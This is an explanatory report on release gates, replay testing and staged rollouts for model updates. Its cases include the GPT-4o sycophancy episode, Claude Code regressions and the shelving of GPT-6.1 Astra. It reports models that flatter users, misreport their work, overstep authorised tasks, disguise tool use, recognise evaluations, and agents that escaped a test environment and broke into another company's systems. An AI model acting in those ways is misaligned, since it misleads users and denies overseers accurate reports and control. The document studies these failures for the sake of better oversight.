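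Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejecting it at the first failure. A loop that ships four times a day would soon need hundreds of comparisons for each update. A more practical rule is to compare each update with a fixed trusted checkpoint and, with a wider tolerance, with the best version since then. The first comparison keeps small permitted losses from accumulating across updates, and the second protects recent gains.

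### How many prompts a gate needs

A rise in harmful answers from 1% to 1.5% means half as many again, but a test suite of ordinary size will usually miss it. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per version, which *AgentAssay* (2026) gives in a one-sided form, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value of z₁ sets the rate of false alarms (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level), and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real change (0.84 for 80%). For 1% and 1.5%, the answer is about 7,700 prompts per version. With 500 prompts, the developer would detect the rise only about one time in nine. Larger rates are easier, and a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 prompts. These must be different prompts, since ten replies to each of 770 prompts carry less information when replies to the same prompt tend to be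 alike.

If a gate runs twenty independent tests, each of which wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will flag it. A developer who ships four times a day would see about four false alarms daily, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. But with 7,700 prompts, this cuts the chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 1.5% from 80% to about 41%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 14,700 prompts.

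The correction can also make harmful updates easier to ship. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain that a gate that blocks an update only when it detects harm becomes easier to pass as the data get noisier or the correction gets stricter. They recommend a non-inferiority test, which allows an update only if the evidence shows that any loss is smaller than the tolerance. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the old version stays.

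In one simulation, an update exceeded the tolerance for harm by a tenth in one of 32 categories, with 512 test cases in each. The gate that tested for harm released the update 99.7% of the time, and the non-inferiority gate released it 2.6% of the time. A gate that tests for harm would do better against a large regression. The non-inferiority gate doesn't need a correction for the number of tests, because an update that is too harmful in one category has to pass that category's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are.

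Such a gate also rejects some good updates. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 1% in both versions and the tolerance is half a percentage point. An unchanged model needs about 4,900 prompts per version to pass one such test 80% of the time. To pass twenty of them together 80% of the time, it needs about 12,200 per version for each test, or nearly 250,000 replies from each new checkpoint. In Zhang, Wu and Qian's experiments with handwritten digits, the gate rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because it had only 35–37 test images per digit.

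Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose that 0.7% of prompts change from a safe answer to a harmful one and 0.2% change the other way. The net rise is again from 1% to 1.5%, but a test based only on the prompts that changed needs about 2,800 prompts in total, rather than 7,700 per version. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same idea to reduce human labelling, since an input on which two models agree can't reveal a difference between them. When its audits had to use labels, they needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random. Its guarantee covers outputs that a fixed answer key can mark, such as classifications, but not the open-ended replies graded by a judge that make up most of a chat model's gate.

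### A test that can stop early

The calculations above fix the number of prompts in advance. Stopping an ordinary test at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate far above 5%, so a developer who wants to check results as they arrive and stop early needs a test designed for continuous checking. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) describes one.

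The test works like a gambler betting that the model has changed. The baseline and the new model answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each reply between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example. Call the scores b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. The gambler starts with wealth W of 1, and each prompt updates it:

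W ← W · (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

ε is the tolerance, the largest change in behaviour that the developer is willing to ignore. If the real change is no bigger than ε, the bets don't gain money on average, and the chance that W ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test raises an alarm at 20, so its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the developer looks. If wealth grew by 2% per prompt, the alarm would come after about 150 prompts.

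Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training. The test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples. When they compared each model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 on groups of unrelated tasks made it more toxic. The tolerance was the distance between ordinary Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, so the test would ignore changes of that size. The test still detected all five fine-tuned versions every time. With a much larger tolerance, equal to the distance between ordinary Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less, it no longer flagged them. In a translation study, the tolerance was the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B,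 a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

Aya-23-8B was the better translator, so an alarm shows a change, which may be an improvement. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe either, because a test for change, like a test for harm, passes a model when the evidence is weak. The test is therefore better suited to rejecting bad checkpoints early than to approving good ones. Richter and colleagues also say that it isn't designed to find changes confined to a few unusual prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger.

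### How a held-out test set wears out

A held-out set is informative only while training and selection stay independent of it. Production data can break that independence without anyone noticing. If staff try gate prompts in the live product, the logging system records them with the model's answers, and the next update may train on them. Users also paste in questions from public benchmarks. The developer should exclude records from test accounts and search each training batch for gate prompts and close paraphrases.

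Reusing a test set to select models makes it less reliable, even if the set never leaks. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful, and tested them on the same data. When any candidate that passed at the 5% level could ship, a harmful one got through 97.5% of the time. A loop that produces one candidate every five hours reaches 100 in three weeks.

Dividing the 5% by 100 brought harmful releases down to 3.0%, and by the formula above, keeping the same chance of passing a good model takes only about 2.8 times as many prompts. But that correction assumes the developer chose the candidates before seeing any results. In a production loop, engineers see that a checkpoint failed, change something and try again, so later candidates depend on earlier results. Zhang, Wu and Qian treat a repair after a failed gate as a new attempt, which needs new data or a testing plan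 fixed beforehand. Telling the training team only whether a checkpoint passed, without scores or example failures, slows the loss of reliability that comes from reusing test data.

A model may also recognise a gate's tests, just as Cassano remarks that models sometimes work out that a coding environment is fake. This can happen without intent to deceive. If the safety examples in training and the gate prompts share a style, such as short, blunt requests with no context, the model can learn to be careful with that style while its behaviour in ordinary conversations changes. The developer can make tests harder to recognise by adapting real requests, with personal details removed, and running them with the same system prompt and tools as the live product.

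Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a persistent set, which stays the same, and a fresh set, which reflects changes in what users ask. They report no experiments, but using both sets makes sense. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes building the persistent set from core tasks and past failures. The developer reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents that the system searches change.

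The fresh set contains prompts that no earlier checkpoint has been run on. Batches can differ in difficulty, so the developer has to run the trusted checkpoint and the new version on the same prompts and compare their results. If the new version matches the trusted checkpoint on the persistent set but does worse on the fresh one, either repeated use has made the persistent set less informative or the fresh prompts cover something missing from it. Reading the failures will usually show which. After its one use as a gate, a fresh batch can go to the training team for development, and its most revealing failures can be added to the persistent set.

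## Why have release gates let bad updates through?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed through the company's full pre-launch review before reaching everyone who used ChatGPT's default model. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later described what each check had shown. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company decided to release the update, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

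### What each check on GPT-4o showed

Engineers had built many candidate versions from slightly different training recipes. OpenAI tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with some of its users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

| Check | What it showed | Effect on the launch |
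|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good scores, including on behaviour | Counted in favour |
| Safety evaluations | Nothing that blocked the launch | Could block, but mostly over help for malicious users |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Could warn, but had no veto |
| Small A/B test | Users liked the new version | Decided the matter |

The offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published behaviour rules discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related issues such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work hadn't yet become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was under way, and that Anthropic had built one in 2022.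 OpenAI also says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus, so its tests concentrated on other uses.

HH's predecessor, a March version called GG, was already too flattering. Soon after the April release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". A sycophancy test that compared HH only with GG would therefore have understated the problem.

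The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training for the update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test had the same bias as training, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both.

Choosing the A/B winner from several candidates made this worse. If user approval is the sum of real quality and flattery, and the two vary independently and equally across five candidates, the candidate with the highest approval will on average be 0.82 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. This is the best-of-n effect from the reward audit, applied to whole models instead of single responses.

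The two accounts differ about the expert testers. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had identified a specific problem it could have tested for, which is a much stronger warning than a feeling that something was off.

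OpenAI then had to choose between its testers' impressions and its favourable measurements. It launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI suspected that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had gone wrong in combination. Changes that each look beneficial can together make a model sycophantic. Suppose that the existing rewards favour correcting a mistaken user over agreeing by 1 point, and that three changes each reduce this margin by 0.4. Correction is still favoured by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but after all three, agreement is favoured by 0.2.

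A developer needs to test only the combination of changes it plans to ship. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, so the interaction between the changes explains why tests of the separate changes found no problem, but not why the final checks passed.

Other accounts put more of the blame on one factor, the weight given to user approval. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams who examined HH found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The changes may still have interacted, since the same weight on user approval does more damage when other changes have weakened whatever restrained it.

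### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Besides treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and, in some cases, to run an "alpha" phase in which users could opt in to test a model before release. It has clearly added the evaluations. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better, on a fixed set of conversations resembling production traffic. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paid users.

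Those are OpenAI's own measurements, and it called the A/B figures preliminary. It had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test results, the model could have learned to avoid what the grader detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, similarly warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice, but it calls the change a large improvement in the short term.

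OpenAI later extended its tests to emotional distress. It worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October 2025. OpenAI reports in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that this work reduced responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. The tests introduced with the update include one for emotional reliance, which OpenAI had only been researching at the time of the GPT-4o release.

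By autumn 2026, OpenAI's system cards regularly covered mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for hallucinations, deception and mental-health conversations with simulated users, but none for sycophancy in its chapters on health and alignment, though tests under other headings may cover it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) lists a benchmark called MentalHealthBench. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from the same month, gives OpenAI's figures for long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which newer models followed the safety policy in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

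Independent researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends reports that a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But GPT-5.6 Terra still gave in to false beliefs in most of Tang and colleagues' long conversations.

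*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by the Russian journalist Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that repeated tests of 50 known model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger. The study covers models from across the industry, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, but it does suggest that sycophancy won't fade as models become more capable.

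The alpha phase is harder to trace. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. Partners who test a model on their own work are a poor substitute for ordinary volunteers, because they may never have the late-night personal conversations in which GPT-4o did the most harm.

OpenAI has not always blocked launches when tests showed regressions. GPT-5's fast version did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, by statistically significant margins. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged its severity low, and the company released the model with a promise of improvements. With GPT-5.5, tests on production-like traffic showed more overconfident answers, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI suspected that its detector was raising false alarms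 and planned to investigate, but released the model. The same tests showed large improvements in other kinds of dishonesty, such as passing off partial answers as complete. The May 2025 policy made reliability a reason to block a launch, but in practice OpenAI seems to have weighed such regressions against the gains.

GPT-5 also introduced a router, which chooses the model that answers each request. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals including when users switch models and the rates at which they prefer responses. Testing the underlying models before launch doesn't cover later changes to the router, and those changes can alter the responses users get even if those models' weights stay the same.

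### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, its coding agent, is a useful comparison because it involved no training. In March and April 2026, users complained that the product had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. All three had passed review, each for a different reason.

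On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking sometimes made the interface seem frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The tests were right, but Anthropic wrongly expected users to prefer the faster option. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so a measure of their behavior would have suggested that they were content. Anthropic reversed the change because users complained.

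On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The company meant to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget and repeat itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that staff were also using different builds from customers.

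The third change is the closest to a model update. Anthropic's newest model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, so the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and shipped the line with the model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company took the line out.

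The original suite evidently lacked a test that would have caught the problem. If a developer cares about 50 behaviours, a change damages two of them, and the gate tests ten chosen at random, the gate will test neither damaged behaviour 64% of the time. Testing 30 behaviours lowers that to 16%. Using more prompts per test or running the same suite for weeks longer wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same ten behaviours more precisely.

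This problem is worse for weight updates. Anthropic's staff could read the new line and guess what it might affect, such as explanations the model needed to keep track of its work. A weight update has no text to read, and it can change behaviour on any prompt. Finding the cause is also harder. Anthropic could delete a line and rerun its tests, but a developer who wants to know which reward signal or data source did the damage has to train another version without it. Anthropic says that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and the effect in GPT-4o also depended on a combination of changes.

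A broad test set also needs enough prompts to detect small drops. If the 3% drop were a fall in success rate from 60% to 57%, a developer would need to run about 4,200 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is expensive for a coding agent, whose tasks can take many steps.

Users can also suggest what to measure. InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from reading files first towards editing first. A gate could measure how often an agent reads relevant files before it edits, and an unexplained change would be a reason to investigate even if task success stayed the same.

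Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, to keep testing the effect of individual lines, and to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

### Updates that a gate did stop

The clearest public case of a blocked release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

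The model had also become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping short, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement and the fault may be connected, since a model that pushes harder through obstacles is more likely to push through ones it should respect. Customers who judged it by finished work might well have preferred it, as ChatGPT's users preferred HH, but this time OpenAI acted on the warning. It planned to find the cause, then continue reinforcement learning on the same base model with rewards for the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

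OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and says that a model must now pass a safety review before internal use and again before public release. OpenAI introduced these requirements after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company was therefore under unusual scrutiny when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was also a major launch. The case is weak evidence of how strictly a developer would review a routine update when under less scrutiny.

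A gate can also force a repair. While testing the next release, GPT-6.2, which came out in November, OpenAI saw that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. But it released the models even though they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also offered a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, although its own system card, as thezvi reads it in *GPT-5.6*, documented a tendency to overstep users' restrictions and to lie. These faults resemble those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. They may differ only in degree, but outsiders can't check that without published thresholds.

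These cases can't show how often gates work. When a bad update reaches users, they complain and the company has to explain itself, but a candidate that fails in testing usually leaves no public trace. Two known failures could be two out of four bad candidates or two out of 200. Even in April 2025, OpenAI's offline tests eliminated most of the GPT-4o candidates, and some of those may have been worse than HH.

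Developers also choose which problems to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of troubling behaviour by its models, including fabricated data and concealed mistakes. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been sporadic and too infrequent, and its specialists said that the industry had no common standard for reporting such cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*. Bad updates that nobody recognises are also missing from the record. GG was in service for about a month before the uproar over HH, and few people outside OpenAI treated it as a failed release at the time.

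### Too few tests, or the wrong rule?

One possible explanation for these failures is that the tests lacked coverage. This fits most of the Claude Code case. Anthropic mentions no internal warning about the length limit or the caching change, so a better decision rule would have had nothing to act on. It also fits part of the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI had no sycophancy test and its reported scores improved once it trained and tested for the problem.

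The other reading is that OpenAI had enough evidence but gave more weight to user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting supports this, because their sources say staff identified the fault before launch. A sycophancy test might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI could have tracked a poor score without letting it block the launch, as it did with hallucination and deception.

The commercial reasons for favouring user approval remain. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" later that year. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's personal notes on the Journal's article, adds that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on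 user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that second-hand account is accurate, OpenAI was able to see before launch that user approval could rise without a matching improvement in the model's abilities.

Even with more tests, release decisions would still need judgement, because models can recognise a gate's tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about what an evaluator wants respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing versions, which is a gate's main job. However, the comparison is less reliable if one version is better at recognising tests than the other, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

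For GPT-4o, the decision rule seems the more serious fault. OpenAI treated a good A/B result as evidence against its testers' concern, although a sycophantic model would be expected to do well in such a test. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that testers raise a concern about 90% of the sycophantic updates and 30% of the others. An update that testers raise a concern about then has a 25% chance of being sycophantic. If sycophantic updates do as well as other updates in A/B tests, a good result leaves that chance at 25%, and if they do better, a good result raises it.

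A sycophancy test would have helped. If it flagged 80% of sycophantic updates and 5% of good ones, a pass would lower the chance that the update was sycophantic from 25% to about 7%, and a failure would raise it to 84%. A tester's warning should therefore delay a release until someone has run a test that could confirm or refute it, but it doesn't have to end the update. The roughly ten weeks between major GPT-4o updates left enough time to write a few hundred test prompts.

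## What does a staged rollout add?

A release gate can test only for problems that the developer has thought of. A staged rollout also shows how a new checkpoint handles real requests, and it limits the damage by exposing a few people to the checkpoint before everyone gets it. A cautious developer might use six stages:

| Stage | Who receives the new model's answers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
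| Replay of logged prompts | Nobody | Misbehaviour on recent real requests |
| Shadow running | Nobody, though the new model answers live requests in the background | Slow responses, crashes, bad answers to today's requests |
| Internal use | Staff | Faults that an expert can notice and describe |
| Opt-in testing | Volunteers | Problems over longer, more varied use |
| Small random share | Perhaps 1–10% of users | Differences that the new version causes |
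| Wider shares, with a waiting period at each | A growing part of the public | Rarer and slower harms |

A five-hour training cycle has no room for all six, so it matters what each one adds.

### Real requests without real users

In a replay, the developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it. A grading model counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, which gives a forecast that the researchers can check after release.

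Across three GPT-5-series releases, replay correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Replay forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with the previous model to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 and the real rate was 32.1. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, and they have since fixed the one they think mattered most.

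Replay avoids one weakness of a gate, because models rarely recognise it as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replays, 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all the standard evaluations as tests.

However, each replay produces a single reply in a conversation that the old model has shaped, so it won't show habits that build up as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, the OpenAI team saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but their graders labelled only the last reply.

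Replay is harder for agents because the developer can't let an untested model act on live systems. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra help, a judge comparing the two mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, when the model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only network access.

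Shadow running also tests the system that serves the model. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long shadow run of a small model that interprets searches on the gaming platform Roblox. The median response took under 200 milliseconds, 99% of responses took under 400, and no request failed. These results show that the model could handle the traffic, but not whether players would find better games.

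*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb ran its new customer-support assistant on real requests and compared its answers with the old assistant's, while customers saw only the old assistant's replies. Reviewers judged 1,173 of the new assistant's conversations before Airbnb widened its release. Airbnb held back one development version that passed the checks for correctness and for keeping to its sources but failed a risk check.

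### Why the live share should be random

Once people receive the new model's answers, the developer needs a fair comparison, which the previous week's figures don't provide. In the ChatGPT data, a typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed system prompts during that time.

Software companies check new versions with canary tests, which *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes at Netflix. The company randomly assigns a small portion of users to either the new version or a copy of the old one. Both groups then experience the same weekends, news events and outages. Airbnb and Roblox assigned each user, rather than each conversation, to a version, which makes sense because trust and irritation carry over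 from one conversation to the next. Volunteers differ from other users in too many ways for the two groups to be compared directly, but a developer can randomise among volunteers.

### When to stop

A stop rule sets out in advance which results will end the rollout. Many of these results are changes in guardrail metrics, which the developer isn't trying to improve but won't allow to get worse. Airbnb's new assistant offered to connect customers with a person much less often (in 2.49% of replies, compared with 9.56%), which could have meant that people who needed staff weren't reaching them. But the share of cases that reached staff barely changed, at 8.20% compared with 8.56%.

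*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that developers typically expose 5–10% of traffic to a prompt change, watch speed, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and roll back immediately if quality or satisfaction falls.

Checking the metrics repeatedly for two days raises the false-alarm rate, as repeated checks do at a release gate. Rerunning an ordinary 5% test ten times as the data accumulate gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and rerunning it a hundred times gives about 37%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's engineers were rerunning tests this way to catch faults early.

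Sequential tests, such as the betting test for release gates, avoid this problem. A simpler one suits rare harms:

1. Send equal numbers of conversations to the old and new versions, and start a score at 1.
2. Each time reviewers confirm a harmful conversation, multiply the score by 4/3 if it came from the new version and by 2/3 if it came from the old one.
3. Stop the rollout if the score reaches 20.

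As in the gate's test, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The alarm comes after about 53 harmful conversations if the new version doubles the rate of harm, and after about 13 if it multiplies the rate by ten. Because tests of harmless updates might otherwise run forever, Netflix's test also stops once any remaining difference is almost certainly too small to matter.

Averages can hide harm in a rollout too. Two versions of Netflix's software can have the same average delay before a film starts even though one makes a few users wait far longer, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays. Sycophancy also varies by topic. An Anthropic study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described both as exceptions. If one conversation in 50 is about relationships,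 an increase there from 25% to 50% would raise the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

Netflix also tests for any difference when a release shouldn't affect a measurement. The same test would help with model updates. Training that targets code editing shouldn't change conversations about relationships, so the developer should investigate any shift in those conversations, even if users seem happier.

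### How rare a harm can a rollout find?

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, so it takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000. A developer who sees no harm in 30,000 conversations can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, a rate below 1 in 10,000 could still mean up to 1,000 cases daily.

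Reviewers also have to recognise the behaviour when it appears. For a behaviour in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a 95% chance of at least one appearance takes about 30,000 conversations, or 60,000 if reviewers miss half the cases. A single odd reply also looks like an accident, so OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) assumes that its audit would reliably identify a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten appearances. A 95% chance of ten appearances takes about 157,000 conversations for the same behaviour. The audit covered about 700,000 replies, so the rarest new behaviour it could count on finding was about 1 in 35,000. Measuring how common a known behaviour is takes less data, and the paper puts the limit for that at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

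Suppose a product handles ten million conversations a day, and the developer gives 1% of them to the new version and another 1% to a control group on the old one. Each group has 100,000 conversations a day. If reviewers recognise every harmful conversation, one day of data gives the following chances, using an ordinary test at the 5% level for the first three rows:

| Change in the rate of harm | Cases in a day, old and new | Chance of detection |
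|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 1.5% | 1,000 and 1,500 | Almost certain |
| From 1% to 1.1% | 1,000 and 1,100 | 59% |
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 45% |
| From zero to 1 in 100,000 | 0 and 1 | 63% chance that it appears at all |
| From zero to 1 in a million | 0 and 0.1 | 10% chance that it appears at all |

A one-day rollout at 1% would probably have caught the calculator hacking that replay missed. At the rates OpenAI measured, the threefold rise had about a 95% chance of being detectable in that day's data, if someone was counting cases of calculator hacking.

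Real classifiers do worse than the table assumes. One that catches every harmful conversation but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations a day alongside 10 harmful ones. Small samples also can't rule out rare risks. When Airbnb compared risks on replayed traffic, it found no significant difference between its two assistants. But with only 2,318 replies from the new one, the upper end of the interval for problems with medical records was 0.3%, or one reply in about 330.

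*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests that developers estimate how likely the model is to misbehave on each prompt in a modest set, then use the riskiest prompts to predict misbehavior over billions of requests. The prompts can come from past use or a small beta test. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, an assumption that is least safe when people start using the model in a new way.

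Ten days at 1% of traffic yields as many conversations as one day at 10%. The longer stage is usually better for finding behavioural problems because it covers weekends and gives slow effects time to appear. The one-day stage is faster and tests the system under a heavier load.

### Three rollouts with published results

After its shadow run, Roblox used one of the new model's outputs, the extra search queries it suggests, for 10% of traffic and kept another 10% as a control. Over four days, the number of games that players found through search and played for more than a minimum time rose by 0.34% per user (p < 0.001). Introducing one component at a time makes a fault easier to trace, but faults that occur only when several components are used together will not appear until later stages.

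Early estimates can be misleading, as Airbnb's rollout shows. At the 5% stage, which had 1,328 users on the old assistant and 1,346 on the new one by 5 March 2026, the rate at which customers solved their problems without staff rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. Over the whole experiment, which ran to mid-April and had about 139,000 sessions in each group, the rise was about 1.8 points. Reliably detecting a 1.8-point gain would have required roughly 30 times as many users as the 5% stage had. That stage was large enough to confirm the big drop in offers to connect customers with a person, and it would also have revealed a serious fault of similar size.

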